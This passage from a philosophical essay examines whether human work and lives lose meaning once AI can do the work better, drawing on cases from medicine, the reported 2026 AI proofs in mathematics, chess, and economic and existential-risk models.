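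Smuts tests this on the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an angel shows the suicidal George Bailey how badly his town would have turned out if he had never been born. Smuts imagines instead that without George, his mother has another son, who gets rich and invests in the town, and his wife marries a more cheerful man. The philosopher Erik Wielenberg says that a life has "external meaning" if the universe is better than it would have been without that life. George's life has none by this standard in Smuts's version. Smuts thinks George still did all that good, though a responsible angel would not show him this other world.

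Smuts gives two arguments against measuring a life's meaning by the difference it makes. First, suppose a second gunman had been waiting in case Lee Harvey Oswald missed President Kennedy. Kennedy would have died anyway, but Oswald still killed him, so people can cause things without making a difference to whether they happen. Second, suppose that without Hitler another Nazi would have carried out the same genocide just as effectively, and that Hitler once gave a hungry child a hot meal the child would not otherwise have had. The meal would then be the only difference Hitler made to the world, and his life would count as meaningful. Smuts finds this absurd and sees no reason to treat good deeds differently from bad ones.

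There may be a reason to treat murdering and curing differently, though. We still blame a murderer if someone else would have killed the victim anyway, because the reason not to murder doesn't depend on what other people will do. But the reason to cure a patient is mostly that he should get well, and that reason is much weaker if he will get well anyway.

Smuts's account also considers the moral worth of the doctor's actions, so it doesn't simply credit her with 95 cures. He describes a woman who devotes her life to treating the sick with leeches and does them terrible harm. He thinks her life is meaningless despite her good intentions. The doctor is nowhere near as bad, but if she knowingly keeps a better treatment from her patients, this should count against her. Arguably she has also caused four deaths. Smuts's account therefore gives good support to a doctor whose backup is no better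 than she is, and much less to one whose backup is an AI that cures more people. It gives no support to a doctor in contented humanity whose patients the AI has already cured, because she causes no cures.

### The rescuer and the keystroke

Suppose Ana swims out and saves a drowning boy while Ben, an equally strong swimmer, waits on the shore in case she gets into trouble. Ana makes no difference to whether the boy lives, because Ben would have saved him, and Ben makes none because Ana does save him. If only making a difference mattered, neither would have anything to be proud of, even though the boy was saved. This is hard to believe, and the boy's parents would certainly thank Ana. Stevenson also denies that a rescue is worth less because someone else was willing to do it.

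In another version of the case, a rescue drone takes Ben's place. Anyone on the beach can launch it by pressing a key, and it would reach the boy sooner than Ana. She looks vain or reckless if she sees the drone and swims out anyway, but her swim is as admirable as ever if she doesn't know about it. So her swim is less admirable when she knowingly chooses a worse way to save the boy, not merely because a better rescuer exists.

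What would have happened otherwise therefore matters most when a doctor is deciding what to do. Afterwards, she can take credit for what she did and why. The retired doctor can keep her pride in those ten years, at least if she couldn't have handed her patients over to the machine. A doctor starting out today can't reason the same way, because she has to choose her work knowing what the machine will do.

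This also explains why effort feels hollow when a keystroke would produce the same result. The person can no longer say she is making the effort to get the result, so she needs another reason. Smuts agrees with Metz that using a results machine adds little meaning to a life, because pressing the button is easy. It would be different if reaching the button were very difficult and dangerous, as in the film *Total Recall*, where the button gives Mars breathable air. But Smuts does not consider someone who owns a results machine and does the work by hand, so that her work is difficult only because she chose to make it so.

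### Product, process and person

Some reasons for doing an activity remain even when a machine can do it better. A commercial bakery bakes for the *product*, so its bakers have little reason to keep baking if a machine makes better bread at a lower price. An amateur who loves kneading dough and getting better at it bakes for the *process*, so he still has reason to bake. A grandmother who wants her grandson to make her birthday cake cares about the *person* making it, and would be disappointed if he bought a better one.

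Most activities mix all of these reasons. The amateur baker may lose heart if his family stop eating his bread, and a patient may want a doctor who has known her for twenty years. When the reasons conflict, it matters who bears the harm. The baker's family can put up with a dense loaf for his sake, so a love of the process can keep home baking going indefinitely. It can't justify keeping surgery in human hands, because patients should not have to accept a higher risk of death so that a doctor can go on enjoying her work.

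### A model of losing meaning while keeping the job

In *Replaceable but Employed*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper published in July 2026, the economist Joshua Gans considers workers who value two things besides pay: producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. A machine that can do the task leaves the usefulness unchanged but reduces the difference the worker makes, even if nobody ever uses the machine.

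Some invented numbers, in thousands of dollars a year, show how this affects wages. Suppose a worker could get 80 elsewhere in a job that means nothing to her. In her present job, she values being useful at 5 and making a difference at 15. The lowest wage she will accept is

80 − 5 − 15 = 60

A machine that does the same work costs 65 to run, so it can't compete with her. But once everyone knows about the machine, she no longer feels that she makes a difference, and the lowest wage she will accept rises to 80 − 5 = 75. The machine is now cheaper than she is, although it has not improved. Gans's main result is that a machine that could not have competed with a worker in her original job can displace her by making the job less meaningful.

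The machine's developer can charge the firm almost 75 and make a profit of nearly 10. The firm pays about 15 more than before, and the worker moves to the job worth 80, which leaves her no better or worse off. Total welfare falls by about 5, so an invention can be profitable even though it lowers total welfare.

If an existing contract fixes wages, workers bear some of the loss themselves. Suppose the contract pays a worker 70, which is 10 more than she needed to stay. If she loses 15 in meaning, the first 10 uses up that surplus, and she will leave unless the firm pays her another 5. Low pay also protects satisfying work from automation less than one might expect, because in the model part of the developer's return comes from the meaning that the machine removes. This can make satisfying, low-paid work the more attractive target.

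Gans also argues that a better machine improves output, while publicity alone only weakens human work. A developer may therefore profit from publicizing a machine before licensing it.

The model relies on an untested assumption that workers value the difference they make, and it leaves open whether they are right to. If Smuts is correct, a worker who is discouraged by an unused machine is mistaken, since she is causing as much good as ever. But her mistake would still raise her wage, and she could lose her job because of it. If a law kept the machine off the market, the difference she actually makes would not change, though a spectacular demonstration of the machine might make her feel that it had.

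### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have had a year of such demonstrations. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. The question was whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time, at least if a smooth outside force acts on it. The models built on an approach that human mathematicians had pioneered. Their proof is 166 pages long and cost at least $15 million in computing. A week after the announcement, Aaronson thought probably no human had read and understood it.

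OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts in October. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The reported proof has 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

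Many mathematicians were not delighted by the Navier–Stokes announcement, which suggests that they want more than to know which statements are true. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would study and simplify over many years until a student could learn them from a textbook. A machine can now produce the solution without any of this happening. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, found that mathematicians were learning little from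 the Navier–Stokes proof.

The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but it also drew criticism. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but points out that what counts as understanding changes. The human proof classifying the finite simple groups covers thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. An AI's proof may also take many mathematicians to interpret, and Nguyen doesn't think that is necessarily a defect.

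Gans is less sympathetic to the medallists. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), he observes that they didn't publish a lament when Grigori Perelman, a recluse, solved another of the seven problems in 2002, but gave him a Fields Medal. He also asks why, if the work is so good for people, they can't ignore the machine's solution and work on the problem themselves.

The comparison with Perelman is not quite fair, because people learned a great deal from his proof. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) describes the proof as the high point of a geometric approach that also explains older results. Gans's question about working on the problem anyway is harder to answer.

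### What mathematicians have lost and kept

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives an example that helps Gans. When he was about eleven, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two positive cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power. He started with cubes, unaware that Leonhard Euler had dealt with them two centuries earlier. He wrote down the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those differences, and so on:

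- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- first differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- second differences: 12, 18, 24
- third differences: 6, 6

He found that if you start with *n*th powers, you always end up with the same number repeated, *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He did not prove the theorem, but he learned a lot from trying. His work on cubes was completely redundant as research, and this did him no harm. Smuts would agree that the work had value, since he thinks an achievement depends largely on being new to the person who does it. He says that if it was good to compose a beautiful song a hundred thousand years ago, it would be good to compose the same song now.

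But Gowers didn't know that the case of cubes had already been settled, and the general theorem that had captivated him was still open. A child who could get the whole proof explained in an afternoon might never start. Gans admits that people need an extra push, and a human mathematician can take that away just as a machine can. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing his best theorem at the bottom of a slide in his last conference talk. He hadn't written up the proof and hoped that some young mathematician would do it for him. He now thinks this was stupid, because claiming the result had removed anyone else's incentive to write it up.

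Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, doesn't expect ever again to prove a theorem because anyone needs him to, and his 13-year-old daughter joked that she had perhaps two weeks left to become a mathematician. If he does prove another theorem, it will be "only" for his own or others' "enjoyment or edification". In the terms used above, he has lost the product as a reason for his work and kept the process. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes what the process is like: staring at a blank sheet of paper, trying to grasp abstract concepts, and bouncing ideas off colleagues. It says nobody would stay a mathematician without finding this satisfying, and expresses both excitement and grief at how AI is changing the profession.

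Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, still ponders his mathematical ideas without AI. In a statement quoted by The Next Web and the University of Edinburgh, he compares such ideas to children, who must grow over the years, and says he doesn't want AI to educate his. But a parent has a reason to raise a child that doesn't depend on how well they do it. A theorem has no such tie to one mathematician, and his colleagues may be content to get it from someone else.

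Students have the most to lose. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk in Berkeley two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Ken Ono, a mathematician who now works for an AI start-up, told an audience of about 150 that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer exists. They got angry and kept interrupting him. An established professor can go on doing mathematics for pleasure, but a student who can't find a post may never get good enough to enjoy it at that level. Daniel Litt, another mathematician, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there is a chance human expertise in mathematics will be "totally lost".

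Some mathematicians think people will still need them to supply understanding. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, calls understanding the world part of what makes life meaningful, but also argues that it is inseparable from usefulness, because people who lack it can't work out what they need to know. Klainerman compares the work of Niels Henrik Abel and Évariste Galois. Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Galois then studied the symmetries of equations' solutions to explain which equations can be solved this way. Mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman expects machines to take over more of the proving and leave people to look for the ideas.

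This division of labour lasts only as long as machines can't do what Galois did. Klainerman denies that AI has shown it can invent new concepts and theories. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year, predicts that within a few years AI will produce insightful definitions and conjectures as well as proofs. Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible, but after this autumn's results, mathematicians would be rash to stake the meaning of their careers on the predictions being wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, sees the same problem. He thinks mathematicians who understood OpenAI's October results could find all sorts of new uses for the ideas, but adds that people could also leave the understanding and the applications to AI.

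The medallists' appeal to understanding covers two things. One is explaining a proof so that others can follow it, which is a product, and a machine may come to do it better than any professor. The other is grasping the proof oneself, which no machine can do for someone else. If AI learns to explain its own proofs well, mathematicians will still be able to understand them as a good student does, but they will lose what a discoverer or a great teacher has. On Metz's theory, as on Knell and Rüther's, that understanding is still a source of meaning, though Metz would not call it great meaning.

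### Why chess and Go are a poor guide

Howlett (2026), in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, reports that one mathematician compared the Navier–Stokes result to the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. The comparison is encouraging in one way, because many people still play chess even though no human has been a match for the best programs for many years. Chess.com announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022, though this number counts accounts rather than active players.

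People still play Go, and professionals now train with programs stronger than AlphaGo. Lee Sedol, who retired after losing to AlphaGo, later told *The New York Times* that he could no longer enjoy the game, but most players never hoped to be the best.

One protection that games have, and that research and care mostly lack, is a rival. A chess player wants to beat the person across the board, and a computer can't do this for her because using one is cheating. A win is worth as much to her as it would have been before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A mathematician who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true has no such opponent, and once a machine has proved it, the question is settled for everyone. Student mathematics contests can ban machines as chess tournaments do, and may well flourish, but they use problems that somebody has already solved.

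Chess is also protected by its audience. People watch grandmasters because they like to see human beings think under pressure, and they would lose interest if the players merely relayed a computer's moves. Their interest gives the best players an income and a reason to train. Mathematics has less of this protection, because few people would pay to watch a mathematician work on a problem for months.

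Patients are even less like spectators, because a doctor's blunders hurt them. A grandmaster's blunder hurts only the grandmaster and can make a game more exciting. A hospital therefore can't protect human work by banning the machines, as a chess tournament does. It could still employ people for the parts of care in which patients want a person. The doctor who cures 95 might then spend her day sitting with patients who want her there while the AI treats them.

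## How much a loss of meaning would count

The doctor who sits with her patients while an AI treats them has lost much of what made her work meaningful, but four more patients in every hundred survive. Few people would want to undo the change on her ward. It is harder to say whether a society would be better off if similar changes left nearly everyone with the same loss.

### Lederman's verdict

Lederman thinks humanity could be much better off in a future where human work is no longer needed. He regards this change as a real loss, because he thinks serving others is good in itself, but he disagrees with "hardline pessimists", who believe the loss would leave humanity worse off on balance.

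Lederman thinks pessimists forget how bad most work is. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice". He had looked for a job that would leave him time for himself, failed to find one, and given up work to read philosophy and do as he pleased. Overworked young people across China took up the idea. Lederman also expects goods more important than work to survive or grow. People would still love their families and friends, and they might enjoy five-day trips to Mars and better art than any human has made. They could learn the piano or run marathons. They would still have the task of shaping their own characters, which no machine can do for them.

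Luo's case is weaker evidence than the list of remaining goods. He was escaping long hours, and shorter hours would have solved his problem without making him useless. His story shows that many jobs greatly reduce people's welfare, but not that being needed is worth little.

Lederman accuses people of narcissism if they regret the end of others' suffering because it stops them being heroes, but this charge also applies only to some cases. Many of the needs that people meet for one another involve no suffering, such as a child's need for help with her reading or a friend's need for a lift to the station, and it isn't narcissistic to want to keep meeting them. Lederman says that in small matters like these, the value of helping one another might outweigh the fact that a robot would do it better.

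Although he has argued himself out of pessimism, Lederman still has fits of dread about once a week. He explains them as grief, like the grief he saw in Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. Young people there no longer speak the local dialects, which have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts and a name for every hundred yards of the path up to the summer pastures. The old people grieve for this, but they don't want to go back fifty years, when they could not be sure of a meal. Lederman thinks it is reasonable to grieve for the loss of needed work in the same way while believing that the world is better without it. In a reply to a reader, he says he wanted to show that much of the hostility to such a future is personal grief and not a well-founded belief that it would be worse.

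Lederman may be right about the cause of the hostility, but a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. His upbringing may have led him to overrate discovery and service, but it may also have helped him notice something valuable that people in another culture would miss. His verdict depends on the claim that love and art matter more than work, which he mostly asserts without argument.

Teslo (2026) reaches the opposite verdict in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*. Teslo, who comes from biology, calls curing disease a noble mission but thinks even this would not be worth permanently downgrading most people's existence. In an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% said they were worried about losing jobs to AI. Teslo believes they fear losing a social role as well as an income, and cites a poll in which Americans strongly preferred new jobs to government payments.

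The polls suggest that people want to work, but nobody asked them whether they would accept more cancer to keep working. Teslo also treats a cure as serving only material needs. But a woman who dies of cancer at forty loses whatever meaning the next forty years would have held, as well as the pleasure. So even someone who cared only about meaning would have to weigh the meaning that cures make possible against the meaning people lose when they become redundant.

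### Outweighed but not compensated

The pessimist can best answer Lederman by accepting that the gains are greater than the loss but denying that they make up for it. Suppose a new drug cures everyone in a hospice where Marta has been a nurse for thirty years. The patients' gain far outweighs Marta's loss, but it doesn't make up for her loss because it goes to them. If the hospice keeps paying her salary, she loses no income, and if she takes up singing and loves it, she has a new good in her life. But she may still miss being someone whom frightened people were glad to see, and neither the money nor the singing replaces that.

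Lederman tends to treat the two ideas as one. He describes hardline pessimists as people who think the overall loss could not be compensated, and he answers that richer love and new art would "more than compensate" for it. Yet the two ideas differ in his own example. Regular meals are worth more than a dialect, but they don't give anyone the dialect back, so the old people can be glad of the meals and still grieve for the dialect.

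This answer means that Marta has a claim on other people's attention even after they have paid her in full, though it gives nobody a reason to withhold the drug. The answer matters more when the gains are small. If a machine could make the hospice's tea slightly faster, the loss to the volunteers who now make it might well outweigh the time saved.

### People who live through the change

Scripter explains why people like Marta may find it so hard to replace what they have lost, however many other activities are open to them. He argues that meaning is "thick", in the sense that a person's ties to what gives her life meaning build up over her lifetime.

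Scripter draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that people have "ground projects", undertakings central enough to give them a reason to go on living. Scripter's example is a long-haul driver who thinks of himself as a trucker and loves life on the road. If self-driving trucks replace him, music may be useless to him as a source of meaning, even if it is an excellent one in general, because he lacks the training and has spent decades becoming someone who doesn't care about it. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem, and a basic income would not solve it.

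Losing his job is worse for the trucker as long as most people work and admire success at work, because he may come to see himself as a failure. Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who link the loss of working-class jobs in the United States to a rise in "deaths of despair".

Scripter distinguishes a "meaning whack", the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life, from a "meaning wipe", the disappearance of a whole kind of source. AI could cause both at once, and he is sympathetic to slowing it down. Delay would help much more with meaning whacks than with meaning wipes. If self-driving trucks arrived over forty years instead of five, most drivers could finish their careers and few young people would build their lives around driving, but the occupation would still disappear. Delay would also harm people if it held back a technology such as a cancer treatment.

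Scripter shows that replacement can fail, but not how often. Most retired people in the studies that Chan and colleagues review adjusted well. If displaced workers got the notice and respect that retired people usually get, fewer of them might suffer the loss that Scripter describes. Some still would, such as a fifty-year-old designer who loves her work and isn't ready for her career to be over.

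### People born later

Scripter limits his argument to the transition and accepts that later generations may have nothing to lament. If meaning depends only on the identities and projects people actually have, those born into contented humanity have no earlier ones to lose and can build their lives around whatever is available to them.

On Wolf's and Metz's theories, a life can lack meaning even if the person has never missed it. A child who grows up in a house without music goes without something good, even though she never had it to lose. In the same way, people born into a contented humanity may go without the meaning that comes from meeting a serious need.

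Later generations may have no grounds to complain about the loss of meaning. If earlier generations had kept AI out of the hospitals, people would have met different partners and had different children, so almost everyone alive in contented humanity a century later would never have been born. They cannot say that the change made them worse off, because without it they would not have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If something is wrong with contented humanity at that point, it is that the world contains less meaning than it could have, not that any particular person has suffered a loss.

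The people with the strongest personal complaint therefore belong to a few generations at most, while any loss that lasts thousands of years falls on people who will probably never feel it.

### Keeping jobs alive by policy

If the loss is real, a government might try to prevent it with a policy of developing AI but keeping it out of work that people's professional identities depend on. Cordasco and Véliz argue that this would not protect self-esteem, which they define as the ability to take pride in one's attainments or advantages.

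One of their examples is a janitor who is proud of supporting his family. Under the policy, he knows that a machine could clean better and that the state could afford to pay him a basic income. He still cleans, and his wages still feed his children, but he may feel his job is a favour to him. Another is a radiologist who wants to spare people from breast cancer. If she really cares about that, she may feel obliged to campaign for the machine that would replace her.

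Workers might protect their pride by deceiving themselves. The radiologist could persuade herself that patients would refuse a diagnosis from a machine. Cordasco and Véliz reply that self-esteem is valuable in itself only when it rests on beliefs that track the truth. A society that shut out AI so its members could feel needed would be like someone who enters Nozick's experience machine to feel accomplished.

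Cordasco and Véliz may overstate how much such knowledge damages pride. Volunteers who restore and run a steam railway know that a bus would carry the passengers more cheaply, and they are proud of the railway anyway. Cordasco and Véliz say that games played for their own sake are meaningful, while jobs done for their own sake are meaningless. A game, like the janitor's job, has an obstacle that exists only because of a rule, but players accept the rule because they want to play, whereas the janitor wanted to be useful. If he came to value cleaning as a craft, as the volunteers value steam engines, he would have less reason to feel humiliated.

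The argument applies only partly to meaning, because self-esteem depends on what the radiologist believes about herself, while on many theories meaning depends on what she does. Like the dermatologist in a clinic without the app, she still finds real cancers. On Metz's theory or Stevenson's, this gives her life meaning even if she can take no pride in it. Wolf would say that the work loses meaning if she stops caring about it. For Kauppinen, its meaning depends on whether pride in such work is still fitting.

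So a ban could preserve meaning where it fails to preserve self-esteem, but some of her patients would die as a result. Metz's rule against causing something bad so that good can come of it seems to forbid this. In the janitor's case, a ban would leave the floor slightly dirtier but kill no one. However, it would protect little that he values, since a basic income could support his family whether or not he cleaned.

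Cordasco and Véliz also consider stopping the development of AI. People could then keep their pride, because nobody would know for certain that a machine would have done better. Mathematicians, at least, lost that uncertainty this year. Cordasco and Véliz reject this option as unfeasible and too costly. They add that it would hardly help workers, citing a 2017 Gallup poll in which about 85% of people did not feel engaged with their jobs.

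### Loss of meaning as an existential catastrophe

Stopping AI might still be justified if the alternative were as bad as extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) examines this definition alongside several others. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) includes cases in which people survive but civilisation is locked into a terrible form "with little or no value". According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopia, Ord allows that most inhabitants of such a world might want it. If contented humanity were a catastrophe, it would belong to this category.

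The word "potential" needs explaining. It could mean the best future that is still possible, but Greaves finds this inadequate. She imagines a global dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. A wonderful future remains possible, so potential in this sense has not fallen much, yet the takeover surely counts as a catastrophe. She prefers to measure potential by expected value, in which each possible future counts in proportion to its probability. Simplified, an event is then an existential catastrophe if

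value before − value after > α × (value before − value if humanity died out at once)

where α is some large fraction. Greaves mostly discusses welfare, but she notes that a big enough loss of some other kind of value could in principle count too.

How much a loss of meaning would count depends on what "value" includes, as some invented scores illustrate. Suppose a future where people still need one another's work scores 70 out of 100 for welfare and 80 for meaning, while contented humanity scores 100 for welfare and 20 for meaning. Extinction scores 0.

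| Measure of value | People still needed | Contented humanity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare alone | 70 | 100 | Gain of 43% |
| Welfare 80%, meaning 20% | 72 | 84 | Gain of 17% |
| Welfare 50%, meaning 50% | 75 | 60 | Loss of 20% |
| Welfare × meaning ÷ 100 | 56 | 20 | Loss of 64% |

If we measure potential by welfare alone, losing meaning is not a catastrophe. Contented humanity might still waste its potential on this measure, for example because its people could be far happier, but that would be a different complaint. If we add meaning as a separate item, contented humanity remains the better future until meaning gets more than a third of the weight, and even at equal weights nobody would compare the loss to extinction. On Hammerton's theory, however, welfare and meaning draw on the same goods, so adding them would count those goods twice.

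A loss of meaning looks catastrophic only if the factors that make a future valuable multiply together, which the research organisation Forethought suggests they may. A person with a good family, a good job and plenty of money can still have a life far short of the best because of severe depression. Similarly, a future could do well in most respects and lose most of its value through a single flaw. If value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average future has only about 0.03 of the maximum value. Forethought adds that the flaw need not make anyone discontented, since people might engineer their own preferences so that mediocre circumstances satisfy them.

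If meaning strictly multiplies the rest of a world's value, a world of healthy people who enjoyed every day but had no meaning would be worth no more than an empty planet, which is hard to accept. Multiplying only part of the value avoids this, but makes the loss of meaning count for less. Contented humanity also keeps love and understanding, which most theories count as sources of meaning, so its score for meaning should not be close to zero.

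Forethought's definition of quantities of value offers a useful check. Suppose the choice is between the certainty of contented humanity and a gamble with equal chances of extinction and the best future humanity could realistically achieve, with as much meaning as you like. By this definition, anyone who hopes for the certainty thinks that contented humanity has more than half the value of the best future. I suspect many people who dread redundancy would still hope for the certainty.

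Permanence matters because a short loss affects only a small part of a long future. With equal weights, contented humanity loses 20% of each year's value. If this lasts for 200 years out of 10,000, and people then return to a more meaningful life with no further loss, the total loss is only 0.4%. The losses that Scripter describes cannot be an existential catastrophe because they pass within a few generations, though they may be terrible for the people who bear them.

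Contented humanity might last much longer than that. Nobody forces its people to rely on machines, so they could in principle change their minds, but they might have forgotten how to do the work or stopped wanting anyone to need them. If the chance of their changing course is as low as the chance of Greaves's dictatorship falling, it adds little to expected value. The important difference is that people who are free to leave may have good reasons for staying. Continuing to teach medicine and engineering to people who want to learn them would take few resources, and it would let later generations make that choice knowing what they were giving up. That seems a much better precaution than withholding treatment from patients.

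### Meaning for humanity as a whole

All of these sums count only the meaning of individual lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that relatively few analytic philosophers now ask about the point of humanity as a whole, though some think this question deserves at least as much attention as the meaning of a single life. If humanity has a meaning of its own, AI might add to it or destroy it without doing the same to the meaning of individual lives.

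In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) discusses Jonathan Knutzen's view that certain further cultural developments would make human history more "collectively meaningful", and that early extinction would be bad partly because it would prevent them. Masny asks what follows if collective meaning works like individual meaning on Wolf's theory. He concludes that our reasons to prevent extinction for the sake of meaning would then apply in more circumstances than Knutzen recognises.

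Neither claim settles what happens when machines take over the culture, but Wolf's conditions can be applied to that case. Humanity would have to care about something worthwhile and be actively engaged with it. If AI ends malaria, the result is certainly worthwhile and most people care about it, but it is less clear whether humanity is actively engaged. People built the AI, just as Aja Huang and his colleagues built AlphaGo, and they deserve some credit for what it does. On that view, the generation that automates medicine could take part in one of the most meaningful episodes in human history, while its descendants, who only inherit the machines, would contribute much less.

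One could also deny that humanity has any meaning beyond that of individual lives. Humanity does not love or intend anything in the way a person does. If meaning belongs mainly to actions, as Metz thinks, humanity can have it only when people act together. Its meaning might then be no more than the meaning of its members' lives, and adding it to the total would count that meaning twice.

People seem to value having a part in something that no individual could do alone. Lederman says the fear of losing this is at the core of his dread. He describes his own work as a backwater, but he understands enough of what others are doing to feel part of a joint effort to advance knowledge and improve the world. Like the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, he fears that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. If so, the great projects might continue,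 but he could no longer feel part of them. Even if the machines explained their work well, he would know about it without having taken part in it.
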